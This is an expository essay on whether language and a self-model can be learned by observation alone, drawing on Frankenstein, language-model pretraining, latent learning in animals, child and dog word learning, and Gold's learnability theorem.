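# Whether a machine that only observes people can learn language and a model of itself without being evaluated

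## What does it mean to learn by watching, without evaluation?

In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein*, the creature that Victor Frankenstein makes and abandons learns to speak by watching a family that does not know he is there. He hides in a hovel beside their cottage and looks in through a chink in a boarded-up window. At first the talk baffles him, because the family speaks quickly and their words have no visible connection with things. After some months he has worked out the names of a few common objects (fire, milk, bread, wood) and can pick out other words, such as *good* and *dearest*, without knowing how to use them. Then a foreign guest named Safie arrives, and the creature follows along as the family teaches her the language. He boasts in chapter 13 that he improved faster than she did. Nobody corrects him or asks him a question until, about a year after he first woke, he knocks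 at the door while the blind old father, De Lacey, is alone. De Lacey hears him speak and takes him for a fellow countryman. By then the creature also knows a good deal about himself. He has seen his face in a pool, noticed that he bears cold better than the cottagers do, and read the journal in which Victor recorded making him.

Linguists, psychologists and philosophers have long asked whether a learner could acquire language and a model of itself just by watching others, and machine learning has made the question practical. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is first trained on an enormous quantity of text that people wrote for one another, in exchanges it took no part in. If watching is enough, such a system might learn a language, and perhaps something about what it is, without anyone setting out to teach it or checking what it had learned.

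Passive observation means learning from data that the learner's own actions did not produce or influence. The creature in *Frankenstein* falls slightly short of this definition. He gathers firewood for the family at night, and in the twelfth chapter he overhears them say *good spirit* and *wonderful* about it, so his own action prompted some of the speech he learns from. Children are much further from the definition. On Stanford Engineering's *The future of language learning*, the cognitive scientist Michael Frank described an experiment in which an adult shows a child a ball and an unfamiliar toy and asks for the "blicket". The child looks up at the adult for help, which invites an answer. A collection of text fits the definition better, because it is complete before training starts and nothing the model does in training can add to it.

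### Prediction loss, feedback and outside testing

"Evaluation" can mean three different things. *Prediction loss* measures how far a model's prediction was from what came next in the data, and the training procedure uses it to adjust the model. *Feedback* is reward or correction given in response to the learner's own behaviour. In *outside testing*, someone else measures the learner, whether or not doing so changes it.

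Feedback, outside tests and prediction loss all have rough counterparts in the cottage. Safie repeats words after her teachers, who can give her feedback by correcting her. The creature practises alone and gets none. Felice Cimatti (2016), in *Frankenstein on Language and Becoming (Post)Human*, points out that an anthropologist among speakers of an unknown language can at least ask them whether he has understood, but the creature cannot. The creature's conversation with De Lacey is an outside test, though De Lacey doesn't know he is giving one. The closest counterpart to prediction loss would be the creature's private surprise when he heard a word used in a way that didn't fit the meaning he had given it.

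Feedback gives a learner less information than prediction loss does. Teaching notes from the Gureckis Lab compare it to a grade in a class, which rises when the student does well but doesn't reveal the right answers. A learner that has only grades has to learn by trial and error. Barto, writing on reinforcement learning (machine learning from reward), adds that such feedback generally reflects the consequences of everything the system has done so far, so the learner also has to work out which action deserved the credit. Parents' replies to a toddler pose the same problem. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026), which treats those replies as a reward signal for a language model, acknowledges that a disapproving reply may concern the child's grammar, a mispronounced word, or a word that doesn't fit what is in view.

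### How next-word prediction works

A language model, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it, is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in their illustration assigns a probability of 0.44 to *all* and 0.33 to *the*, and spreads the rest over other words. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words; the difference does not matter here.)

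Suppose the text so far is "The fire is low, bring in more", and the model gives *wood* a probability of 0.25 as the next word. If the next word is *wood*, the loss is −log 0.25, or about 1.39 using natural logarithms. The loss would have been 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 4.61 at 0.01, and zero at 1. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss. If this raises the probability of *wood* to 0.30, the loss falls to 1.20.

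Calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. The network's last step converts a score for every word in its vocabulary into probabilities. Raising the score of *wood* lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, while raising the score of any other word increases the loss at a rate equal to that word's current probability. A wrong word with a high probability therefore gets a stronger correction than one with a low probability. The procedure carries this calculation back through the network to each weight, then repeats it for each word that follows.

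Over a sentence of *l* tokens the total is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{l-1} \log P(t_{i+1} \mid t_{\leq i};\, \theta)$$

where θ stands for the weights and each term is the loss on one token given all those before it. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) uses exactly this formula as its model of a child's passive exposure to speech. It then alternates the two kinds of learning, with three steps of prediction for every step of reinforcement learning on corrective feedback, so both sit side by side in one training loop and an experimenter can switch one of them off.

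A learner can be a mere observer even when a procedure marks its every guess, because no one has to do the marking. The text itself is the supervision, according to lecture slides from Waterloo NLP, since whoever holds the text already has the correct next word. Jurafsky and Martin explain the process with a game that goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a passage word by word, hears the right word after each guess, and continues from the correct text. Anyone can play it alone with a book and a card to cover the rest of the line. A wrong guess doesn't change the passage, because the correct word takes its place. This changes only when a model generates text, since each word it picks then becomes part of the input for the next prediction, and the model is, in a small way, acting.

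In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting other people's text in this way. The model is evaluated in the sense that a prediction loss is computed at every step, but pretraining doesn't require evaluation in the other two senses, feedback and outside testing.

In practice, engineers monitor models during training. A textbook chapter from the publisher Manning recommends tracking the loss on a validation set, a portion of text kept out of training, to gauge how well the model is doing. This loss uses the same formula as the training loss, but it serves as outside testing because engineers read it without using it to update the weights. They may still stop the run early or discard a version because of what they see, so testing can shape a learner that never receives a reward.

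### Weights, activations and base models

A model's weights hold what it has learned. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters (the weights and a related set of numbers called biases) and was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. Jurafsky and Martin note that when a user types a prompt, the context and the activations change but the weights do not.

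A *base model* is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained on instructions or rewards. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. One common form, instruction tuning, uses questions and commands paired with suitable responses.

Predicting words well requires more than grammar. Jurafsky and Martin's examples include a sentence about roses, dahlias and peonies that ends in *flowers*, one that gives the square root of 4, and one that names the author of *A Room of One's Own*. A model that lowers its loss on sentences like these learns some botany, arithmetic and literary history, though the training procedure has no separate goal for any of them. It can learn prejudices the same way, for instance that a professor is a *he*.

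### Capability and performance

What a model has picked up and what it displays can come apart. *Performance* is what a system does in a given test. *Capability* is what it can do under some specified conditions and effort. A base model has had no special training in answering questions, but if the prompt is a question followed by the letter A and a colon, an answer is the likeliest continuation and the model will tend to supply one. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt often improves the score further. Jurafsky and Martin cite findings that this can happen even when the answers in the examples are wrong, which suggests that the examples mostly convey the task and the format. The weights are the same throughout, so the low score and the high score belong to one model, and the low one understated what it could do. (When a hidden ability counts as present but unexpressed, and when as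 simply absent, takes stricter criteria than this.)

Some researchers doubt that speakers have an underlying ability that their performance could understate. *CALaMo* (2023), a framework for assessing language models, starts from a common formula for language acquisition, A: C × I → Λ, in which a learner of computational complexity C, exposed to input I, ends up with a language Λ. It treats Λ as an abstraction that a linguist builds from the speaker's behaviour, rather than as a property of the speaker. This seems right about descriptions of a language, since the grammar a linguist would attribute to Shelley's creature depends on which of his sentences the linguist hears. It is harder to accept about the ability itself, because the creature put off his visit for months, and he seems to have known French before he made it. A capability in the sense used here belongs to the system, but any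 claim about it has to name the conditions under which someone could observe it.

### Three grades of self-model

A *self-model* is information a system holds about itself and can use. The least demanding kind consists of facts about what sort of thing the system is. The creature learns these from the pool and, above all, from Victor's journal. For a language model, they would include that it is a neural network and that it processes text as tokens. Such facts can come entirely from outside, but a description of language models in general becomes part of a self-model only if the system treats it as applying to itself.

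Knowledge of one's own tendencies requires more. In chapter 15 of *Frankenstein*, the creature notices how much his understanding improves each day, so he delays meeting the family. A model with this kind of self-knowledge could predict, before attempting a long multiplication, that it would probably get the answer wrong. That tendency comes from its own weights, so a text about other models might describe it badly.

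The most demanding grade for a machine is access to its own current internal state. In a language model, that state is its activations, and no author of the training text could have written down what they would be at a given moment. *Introspection* is an accurate report of such a state, caused by the state itself and not inferred from outside evidence. If a model reports that it is unsure because questions of that sort are usually hard, it has made an inference, possibly a good one. The report would be introspective only if it described something in the model's own processing.

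The creature feels hunger, cold and pain before he knows any words, and learns what he is only at the end, whereas a system that starts from text learns the general facts first. Cimatti, who uses the ideas of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan to interpret the novel, holds that no self can form without other people's responses, but a self-model as defined here is less than a self.

### Where pure observers exist

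The chatbots that people use learn from feedback as well as observation. After pretraining they go through post-training, a term Jurafsky and Martin use for instruction tuning, preference alignment (which steers a model toward the responses people prefer) and reinforcement learning for reasoning. Instruction tuning can still be prediction of text that someone else wrote, but reinforcement learning is feedback in the full sense because it rewards the model's own output. Developers also test these models heavily, on exam questions and much else. An able chatbot is therefore poor evidence of what watching alone can do, and answering that question requires studying base models or systems that researchers build for the purpose.

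Many of the second kind come from BabyLM, a research competition that began in 2023, in which entrants train models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) gives the limits for the two main tracks as 10 million and 100 million words, and describes a separate track for models that learn by interacting with a bigger model. Frank estimates that a toddler is exposed to about a million words a month, so reaching 100 million would take a little over eight years. GPT-3, an OpenAI model that he describes as several generations old, had 500 billion words of training text, which would take more than 40,000 years at the same rate. Competition rules also have to distinguish the size of the collection from the number of words the model processes. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-word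 article presented ten times, which is still one article but counts as ten thousand words of exposure.

Because experimenters control all the input to these small models, they can add feedback at a known point and measure its effect. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) took a model pretrained on 900 million words and gave it a further million words of interactive reinforcement learning, in which a teacher rewarded its storytelling. The model's scores on most of the BabyLM measures of grammatical competence barely changed. It got better at keeping track of characters and objects, but its score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, fell by 0.7 percentage points. This suggests that the model had learned most of its grammar before it received any feedback, though a teacher that corrected grammar instead of rewarding stories might have had more effect.

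## Do people and animals learn by watching, without reward or test?

Psychologists first withheld reward from rats, and then introduced it at a chosen moment, almost a century before anyone did the same with a small language model. According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, an influential theory at the time, an animal repeats an action because it has brought the animal something satisfying. If all learning works that way, a rat that wanders through a maze and finds no reward at the end should learn nothing about the maze.

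### Rats in mazes without food

Hugh Blodgett tested whether rats learn a maze without reward in *The Effect of the Introduction of Reward upon the Maze Performance of Rats* (1929). He ran three groups of hungry rats through a six-unit maze once a day and counted how often they entered blind alleys. One group found food at the end of every run, another only from the seventh day on, and the last only from the third day on. On unrewarded days, the rats in these two groups ate later in their home cages. Their errors hardly fell while the maze had no food, but dropped steeply the day after each group first found it.

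Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a longer maze of 14 units. Some of their rats found food every day, some never did, and a third group found food only from the eleventh day. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, shows that the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had been fed in the maze from the start. Those rats had improved gradually over many daily meals, so a single meal can hardly have taught the third group the whole route. Tolman concluded that the third group had been learning the layout all along but had no reason to use it. Most of what these rats knew by day 10 therefore did not show in their error counts. Psychologists use the term *latent learning* for learning that has no immediate benefit and shows only when a later task requires it. Ormrod (2008) concludes from the result that reward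 may matter less to learning than behaviourists had supposed and that an animal can learn without changing its behaviour.

Clark Hull, Kenneth Spence and other psychologists who thought reward essential to learning could reply that no run in these mazes was wholly unrewarded, because at the end someone lifted the rat out and took it back to a cage where it would later eat. The error curves give this some support, since even the rats that never found food in the maze improved over the 17 days, though, as Macmillan's *Latent Learning* notes, not by much. Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl also reported in 1951 that rats cut down their visits to blind alleys with no obvious reward. But if being carried back to the cage was enough to teach the route, then food did little for learning and mainly improved performance. Hull moved some way towards this view in his 1952 theory, in which the size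 of a reward affects how readily an animal uses a habit but not how strong the habit is.

An experiment by Spence and Ronald Lippitt (1946) was harder for Tolman to explain. They ran thirsty rats in a Y-shaped maze with water down one arm and food down the other. When they later made the same rats hungry instead of thirsty, the rats kept choosing the water arm. They had come upon the food repeatedly but seemed to have learned nothing useful about where it was. So exposure alone does not guarantee learning, and what an animal wants at the time may affect what it learns.

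None of these rats was a passive observer, because each chose its own path and so determined what it saw. John McNamara, John Long and Edward Wike (1956) instead carried rats through a T-shaped maze in a basket and fed them on one side of it. When the rats later walked the maze themselves, they chose the fed side about as often as rats that had always walked, as long as there were landmarks outside the maze to steer by. Unlike Blodgett's rats, however, the carried rats had been fed.

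### Children who saw someone else punished

In *Influence of Models' Reinforcement Contingencies on the Acquisition of Imitative Responses* (1965), Albert Bandura tested whether children learn actions by watching them, without performing them or being rewarded. He showed 66 nursery-school children a five-minute film in which an adult attacks an inflatable doll in four unusual ways, such as hitting it with a mallet, and says a particular phrase with each. The film had three endings. In one, a second adult praises the attacker and hands out sweets and drinks; in another, the second adult scolds and smacks the attacker; in the third, the attack has no consequences. Each child then spent ten minutes alone in a room with the same kind of doll and other toys, while observers behind a one-way mirror counted imitations.

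Children who had seen the attacker punished imitated less, and the difference was largest among the girls. Bandura then offered every child juice and stickers for each thing they could reproduce from the film, and the differences between the three groups disappeared. The children in the punishment group had learned as much as the others but had not shown it earlier.

This is one of the cleanest cases of learning by watching in the older literature. The children did nothing during the film, nobody rewarded them for paying attention, and the later offer of stickers could not have taught them what was in it. But preschool children can already swing a mallet and repeat a phrase, so the film only had to teach them new combinations of things they knew how to do, and learning a language requires far more than that.

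### Kanzi and his mother's lessons

Kanzi, a bonobo who died in 2025, is the best-known animal to have picked up symbols from lessons meant for another. Science News' *A ‘talking’ ape’s death signals the end of an era* gives the usual account. The psychologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh tried to teach a system of symbols to a bonobo named Matata. Matata didn't learn it, but her adoptive son Kanzi, who was present at the lessons, did. According to this account, he absorbed language as a human infant does.

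The original report, *Spontaneous Symbol Acquisition and Communicative Use By Pygmy Chimpanzees (Pan paniscus)* (Savage-Rumbaugh, McDonald and colleagues, 1986), gives a less tidy account. Kanzi came to the research centre at six months with Matata, whom the researchers call simply his mother. They tried to teach her eight *lexigrams*, geometric symbols on keys that lit up when touched. She quickly started using them but never properly grasped that each one stood for one thing. Kanzi was free to watch, but the staff generally tried to keep him busy with something else because he disrupted the sessions by leaping on Matata's head, her hand or the keys.

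From the age of about a year and a half, Kanzi grabbed at the symbols as they appeared on a screen. He also pressed keys and ran to the vending machine, so he had probably worked out that keys produced food. Nothing he did suggested that he knew which symbol went with which food. He did use one lexigram, *chase*, to start a game, shortly after he had begun clapping his hands to ask for the same thing. He had little need for the others, since he could nurse from Matata or snatch food from her.

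When Kanzi was two and a half, Matata went away for four months to breed. He immediately stopped flailing at the keyboard and began searching for particular keys. If he asked for an apple or a banana and someone offered him an apple, a banana and an orange, he took the one he had asked for. He could also touch the right symbol when someone asked him to name one of the fruits, even if he did not want to eat any of them.

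Kanzi's case resembles that of Tolman's rats, and Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues believe he had learned a good deal before he showed it. They point out that his younger half-sister Mulika, who never saw Matata's lessons, made slower progress at first. That comparison is weak, because Mulika started at about a year old and her keyboard had 256 symbols, while Matata's had only eight. Nobody formally tested Kanzi before Matata left, so how much he knew by then can only be inferred.

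The word *absorbed* fits the next stage rather badly, because the people around Kanzi gave him feedback. They spoke to him all day and pointed to lexigrams as they did so. While tickling him, for instance, a teacher would say that she was tickling Kanzi and point to the lexigrams for it. People also answered his key presses as if he meant them, even when they did not think he did, because they held that children come to speak with intent partly through adults who treat them as already doing so. If he failed at an informal request, they showed him what to do. Nobody drilled him or made his food depend on learning symbols, but an animal that presses *apple* and gets an apple is still finding out what the key does.

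The way Kanzi learned the symbol for strawberries shows how much of this was interaction. One day, while he was eating mushrooms on a trail in the woods, his companions told him about a place with strawberries and made a show of excitement. He copied their use of the symbol and went with them. For several days he used it only while eating mushrooms at that same spot, to ask to go to the strawberry site. When he got there, he could not use it to name the fruit. Later he asked for strawberries at the site, and he responded to *hide strawberries* by running to grab them first. He could pick out the symbol in a formal test only after that.

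By the age of 46 months, Kanzi had at some point met the researchers' criterion for more than forty symbols. He had to use each symbol appropriately and unprompted on nine of ten occasions, then show on nine of ten further occasions that he meant it, for example by leading someone to the place he had named. He can have learned at most eight of these symbols from Matata's lessons. Combinations of symbols made up only 6 percent of what he produced, so the evidence is much more about words than grammar.

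In tests at the end of the period, an experimenter spoke a word and Kanzi chose among lexigrams that a second person had arranged behind a folding blind, out of the speaker's sight. He failed one of 66 words. He failed 15 when a speech synthesizer spoke the words in a flat mechanical voice, and the researchers had trouble understanding many of the same ones. Two common chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin, had learned lexigrams through years of training and could match all 30 of their test photographs to symbols, but they scored at chance with spoken English. In another test, Kanzi led a woman who had never been in the 55-acre wood to each place he had picked out on a board or from photographs. He took the shortest route every time except once, when he went by way of a back fence he was not normally allowed to visit.

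Mulika's tests bear more directly on learning that does not show in everyday behaviour. At first she used the *milk* symbol for nearly everything, including requests to be picked up and carried outdoors, and by 22 months only a handful of symbols had passed the strict criterion. Her keepers thought she knew just a few well enough for a formal test, but testing showed that she knew 42, including several she had never used.

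Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues call their account of Kanzi a description of events, not an experiment. It shows that at least one ape could learn dozens of symbols, and understand spoken words, without lessons aimed at him. It doesn't show how much he learned from watching Matata and how much from the people who, throughout his childhood, played with him, took him to food and responded to whatever he pressed. Age may also have mattered. Matata, a wild-caught adult, had more trouble with lexigrams than Sherman and Austin did, and the laboratory later reported that bonobos introduced to the symbols at about three did not pick them up as Kanzi had. Too few animals were studied to rule out other explanations, such as differences in how attached they were to people.

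### Dogs and toddlers that overhear

Experiments on overhearing more strictly separate what the learner watches from what the learner does. The best recent one uses dogs. Most dogs are poor subjects because they never learn the names of objects. *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog (Canis familiaris)* reports that dogs chosen at random don't learn them even after months of intensive training, although they learn commands such as *sit*. A very few dogs, which researchers call Gifted Word Learners, pick up the names of their toys, sometimes hundreds of them, just from playing with their owners. Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2023) recruited 41 for *A citizen science model turns anecdotes into evidence*, and The Star's *How smart hounds learn* (2026) puts the number now known at about 50. Breed is only part of the explanation. All seven dogs that learned names in *Word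 learning dogs (Canis familiaris) provide an animal model* were border collies, but 18 other border collies in the study showed no sign of learning any.

Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2026), in *Dogs with a large vocabulary of object labels learn new labels*, introduced new toys to ten gifted dogs, seven of them border collies, in two ways. In one, the owner showed the dog a toy and repeated its name. In the other, the owner and a relative passed the toy back and forth and talked about it to each other while the dog watched and got no attention. The dogs heard each name for eight minutes in total, in short sessions over four days. They could also play with the toys, but nobody spoke the names during play. Afterwards the owner sent the dog into another room, out of sight, to fetch one of the two new toys from among nine familiar ones.

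PETBOOK's *Like Toddlers! Dogs Learn Words Just by Eavesdropping on Us* (2026) reports that the gifted dogs brought the right toy 92 percent of the time after direct teaching and 83 percent after overhearing, a difference that was not statistically significant. Seven of the ten beat chance in both conditions. With eleven toys, chance was only 9 percent, and a dog that simply preferred new toys would easily beat that. In a comparison group of ten ordinary dogs, six did choose new toys more often than chance, which the researchers attributed to a preference for novelty. But a dog that always chose one of the two new toys would be right only about half the time, and the gifted dogs did far better.

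The dogs' first attempts are the most informative, since a dog might learn a toy's name during the test from how its owner reacts when it brings the toy. Vetmeduni's *How dogs learn by overhearing* reports that on the first request for each toy, the dogs were right 80 percent of the time after direct teaching and 100 percent after overhearing. There were too few of these trials for the difference to mean much, but the dogs had evidently learned the names before they were tested.

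The dogs' task was less like ordinary eavesdropping than some of the coverage suggests. In WBHM's *These dogs can learn new words just by eavesdropping*, the language scientist Rochelle Newman points out that the owners talked to each other much as people talk to dogs. A typical sentence was "This is your armadillo", followed by remarks on the armadillo's ears, feet and tail. In a further experiment, the owner dropped the toy into a bucket, then named it while speaking to the dog and glancing at the bucket, so the dog was not overhearing. DeMarco reports in *Some Dogs Can Learn New Words Just by Eavesdropping* that five of the eight dogs in that experiment learned the names. Juliane Kaminski, a comparative psychologist quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Some Dogs Are ‘Gifted Word Learners’ That Learn Language by Eavesdropping*, thinks "word learning" in the linguist's sense is too strong a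 term for any of this.

The dogs already had large vocabularies before the experiment, built up in play with owners who responded to them. They could therefore infer that an unfamiliar word was probably the name of the unfamiliar toy, which a dog that knew no names could not do. Dror and colleagues show that a dog with this background can learn a new word by observation. How the dogs learned their first words is still unclear. The researchers suspect that the causes are specific to each dog, according to a passage quoted in The Debrief's *Some “Gifted” Dogs Learn Words by Overhearing Conversations*.

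Children commonly learn words by overhearing them. *Learning Words through Overhearing* (Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan, 2001) compared two-year-olds whom an adult addressed directly with two-year-olds who listened while the adult talked to someone else. The older two-year-olds learned new object names and verbs equally well either way. The younger ones did too with object names, but their results with verbs were less clear. Floor and Akhtar (2006) extended the finding to 18-month-olds, the age group to which the dog researchers compare their animals.

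Children may learn from overheard speech more easily in a quiet laboratory with one interesting object than they do at home. Adriana Weisleder and Anne Fernald (2013) recorded whole days in Spanish-speaking homes in the United States and found that the amount of speech adults directed to a child predicted the child's vocabulary size at age two, while the amount the child overheard did not. The finding is a correlation, and it doesn't show that the children learned nothing from other people's talk. But it suggests that most household conversation is harder to learn from than an adult holding up a toy and saying its name four times, perhaps because the talk is fast or about things the child can't see.

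### Live speakers and recordings

In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (2003), Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu tested whether infants learn as well by watching or hearing a recording as they do from a live person. Nine-month-old American infants had twelve sessions, each about 25 minutes long, with Mandarin speakers who read to them and played with toys. Afterwards the infants could tell apart two Mandarin consonants that English does not distinguish, about as well as infants growing up in Taiwan. Other infants who got the same material from the same speakers on video, or on sound recordings alone, did no better than infants who had heard only English.

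This is strong evidence about babies and television, but it may not apply to machines. The recordings contained the sounds to be learned, and a machine has since learned some word meanings from video shot by a camera on a child's head. The infants probably lacked something to make them pay attention. Sarah Roseberry Lytle, Adrian Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl (2018) later let infants of the same age start Mandarin videos themselves by touching a screen, and found better signs of learning in those who watched with another baby than in those who watched alone. The other baby knew no Mandarin and did not correct them. A language model does not have a comparable problem with attention, because it trains on every token.

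In *Language Learning with Restricted Input* (1981), Jacqueline Sachs, Barbara Bard and Marie Johnson described a case close to a natural version of the experiment. Jim was a hearing child of deaf parents, who did not speak to him much and did not sign with him. He got most of his English from television, and some from playing with other children. At three years and nine months he could speak, but he was behind for his age and used odd structures that other children don't typically produce at any stage, such as "Off my mittens". After he began regular conversations with an adult, he improved fast, and within months the oddities had largely gone.

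Jim had learned some language from television, including a fair number of words, although people often cite his case as proof that children cannot learn a language that way. He had not learned well how to put the words together. He may have recovered quickly because conversation supplied something that television lacked, such as speech fitted to what he was trying to say. Or he may have known more than he could yet organise into sentences and needed only some practice. We can't tell which from one child whose circumstances were unusual in several ways.

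### Language that never showed in speech

Eric Lenneberg's *Understanding Language without Ability to Speak* (1962) reports on an eight-year-old boy who had never been able to speak. An inborn defect prevented him from controlling his speech muscles, and he made only cries and grunts that people around him could sometimes recognise as attempts at words. Lenneberg found that he nevertheless understood English. The boy followed fairly complex spoken instructions and could answer questions about a short story by nodding or shaking his head.

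Some theories of the time held that a child learned language by producing sounds, imitating adults and receiving reward for whatever came close. This boy had never produced a correct utterance for anyone to reward, so he must have learned to understand language another way, probably by listening. But he could also do as he was told or fail to, and the adults around him would have reacted accordingly. He therefore learned without practice in speaking or correction of his speech, but with the rest of a child's social life in place. The case is stronger evidence that testing only speech can miss what a person understands, since anyone who judged his English that way would have concluded he had none.

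Adopted children can keep knowledge of their first language without being aware of it. A child who moves to a new country in infancy and never hears the first language again normally forgets it. Christophe Pallier and colleagues (2003) looked for what remained in eight adults who had left Korea for France between the ages of three and eight. The adoptees couldn't pick out Korean sentences from sentences in other foreign languages, and their brain scans showed no response to Korean that was absent in French people. These results suggested that French had completely replaced Korean.

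Lara Pierce, Denise Klein and colleagues reached a different result in *Mapping the Unconscious Maintenance of a Lost First Language* (2014). They scanned girls aged 9 to 17 while the girls compared syllables that carried Chinese tones, the differences in pitch that distinguish Chinese words. Some of the girls had been adopted from China, at an average age of about one, by French-speaking families in Canada and had no conscious memory of Chinese. Their brains responded to the tones in the same left-hemisphere region as the brains of girls who spoke both Chinese and French. Girls who had only ever known French did not show this pattern. The adoptees could not understand Chinese, but about a year of early exposure still affected how their brains processed its tones after more than a decade of disuse.

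In *Early Development of Abstract Language Knowledge* (2017), Jiyoun Choi, Anne Cutler and Mirjam Broersma trained Dutch adults who had been adopted from Korea as small children, and a matched group of native Dutch speakers, to hear a distinction among Korean consonants that Dutch lacks. Before and after the training, participants repeated Korean syllables aloud and Korean listeners judged their pronunciation. The adoptees improved more. Both groups had the same training, so the training alone can't explain the difference. The same kind of comparison can help show whether a machine has a hidden capability. Half of the adoptees had left Korea before they were six months old, too young to have said a word of Korean, and they did as well as those who had left at 17 months or later.

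## Can grammar be learned from examples alone?

The Korean adoptees had stayed sensitive to some of the sounds of a language. Grammar is harder to learn by listening, because it also rules out sentences, and nobody says those sentences aloud to mark them as wrong. A child who hears *the dog barked* and *the dogs barked* has heard nothing that rules out *dog the barked*.

E. Mark Gold stated this problem mathematically in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). His abstract starts with a class of possible languages and a method of presenting information about the one the learner has to identify.

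### Gold's theorem

In Gold's model, a language is a set of strings, which are its valid sentences. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target, and receives strings from the target one at a time. Every string in the target eventually appears, and no others do. After each string, the learner guesses which candidate is the target and gets no feedback. It succeeds if, after some finite number of strings, it guesses the target and never changes its guess again. It doesn't have to know that it has succeeded. The same procedure must work whichever candidate is the target and whatever order the strings arrive in.

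The standard example of failure uses only the letter *a*. The candidate language L₁ contains only the string *a*, L₂ contains *a* and *aa*, and in general Lₙ contains every string of *a*'s up to length n. Another candidate, L∞, contains every string of *a*'s, however long.

A learner could always guess the smallest candidate that fits, so that after *aaa* it guesses L₃. This works for every finite candidate, but if the target is L∞, the learner keeps revising its guess forever. If it instead guessed L∞ from the start, it would be wrong about every finite candidate and would never find out, because every string it heard would also fit L∞. A compromise, such as switching to L∞ after a string of a hundred *a*'s, fails on L₁₀₀ and every larger finite candidate.

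No cleverer strategy exists. Suppose that some learner could identify every finite candidate. An opponent who sees its guesses can defeat it as follows:

1. Present *a* again and again. The target might be L₁, so the learner must name L₁ at some point.
2. As soon as it does, present *aa* again and again. Everything so far fits L₂, so the learner must eventually name L₂.
3. Switch to *aaa* until the learner names L₃, then to *aaaa*, and continue in this way without end.

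The resulting sequence contains every string of *a*'s, so it is a valid presentation of L∞. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never settles on L∞. The argument holds whatever the learner's memory, speed or method.

Gold proved that, in general, no learner can succeed on a list that includes every finite language and at least one infinite one. The standard families of formal grammars all define such lists. Corrections would remove the difficulty. If someone also presented strings labelled as not in the language, the bold learner could start with L∞ and switch to L₃ after learning that *aaaa* was invalid.

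Gold's theorem establishes that a learner facing an opponent like his needs some restriction on the candidate languages it considers. Because parents seldom correct grammar systematically, the theorem also looked like a proof that children can't learn language by exposure alone. Chater and Vitányi, in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language* (2007), observe that many cognitive scientists have read it that way. Some went on to conclude that children must be born with knowledge of what human languages can be like. But the theorem is about lists of candidates, and no single language is unlearnable in Gold's sense, since a learner whose only candidate was English, for example, would succeed before it heard a word.

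### Which lists a learner can manage

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly what that restriction must be. Each candidate must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its own strings, not all of which appear in any smaller candidate inside it. (A learner that is a computer program also needs a procedure for listing the strings in each tell-tale.) Once the learner has heard the whole tell-tale, it can safely guess that candidate, because the target cannot be a smaller candidate inside it. If the guess is wrong, the target must contain a string that the guess lacks, and the learner will eventually hear that string and can reject the guess.

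The string *aaaaa* is a tell-tale for L₅, since every candidate that contains it is at least as large as L₅. L∞ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its strings has a longest member. If that member has 40 *a*'s, then L₄₀ contains the whole set and is smaller than L∞. The cautious strategy works if L∞ is removed from the list. It also works if L∞ stays and every finite candidate larger than L₁₀₀ is removed, because a string of 101 *a*'s can then come only from L∞.

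A learner can succeed even when the list of candidate languages is infinite and full of infinite languages. Suppose that each candidate contains every string of *a*'s except one. If the learner always guesses the candidate that lacks the shortest string it has not yet heard, it will eventually be right. In this list, no candidate contains another. Learning can fail only when candidates are nested in a certain way, so that a learner can guess too large a language and hear nothing that would correct the guess.

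Something must therefore keep a child from guessing a grammar that allows too many sentences, or lead the child to abandon that guess later. It could be inborn knowledge of grammar, but Angluin's condition is equally consistent with a limited memory or a general preference for simple explanations, neither of which is specific to language.

### What a learner can infer from silence

Gold's opponent watches the learner and picks each string to mislead it, which people don't do when they talk. In 1969 James Horning instead assumed that sentences arrive at random, with probabilities set by the speaker's grammar. His learner weighs each grammar by how plausible it was initially and how probable it makes the sentences heard so far. Horning showed that such a learner can identify grammars of a kind that Gold's learner cannot identify, though both hear only valid sentences.

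The strings of *a*'s show how. Suppose that speakers of L∞ say *a* half of the time, *aa* a quarter of the time, *aaa* an eighth, and so on. One string in eight will then be longer than *aaa*. Suppose also that speakers of L₃ use their three strings in the same proportions to one another. Each string of three letters or fewer is then 8/7 times as probable under L₃ as under L∞. If the learner starts out undecided between the two, its odds in favour of L₃ after N short strings and no long ones are

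$$\left(\frac{8}{7}\right)^{N}$$

That comes to about 14 to 1 after 20 strings and about 800 to 1 after 50. A single *aaaa* would bring the odds to zero. No one has told the learner that *aaaa* is invalid. Its evidence is that the string has not appeared, although L∞ predicts that it should.

A language model gets this kind of evidence automatically. Its probabilities must add up to one, so any probability it assigns to sentences nobody says leaves less for the sentences people do say, which raises its prediction loss.

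Chater and Vitányi consider the extreme case, an ideal learner that considers every computable explanation of what it hears and favours the short ones. They build on a 1978 theorem by Ray Solomonoff, which shows that the squared differences between this learner's predictions and the true probabilities have a finite expected total, even over an endless text. The errors must therefore shrink towards zero for almost any text that a computable process with some randomness could produce, so exposure alone is enough in principle.

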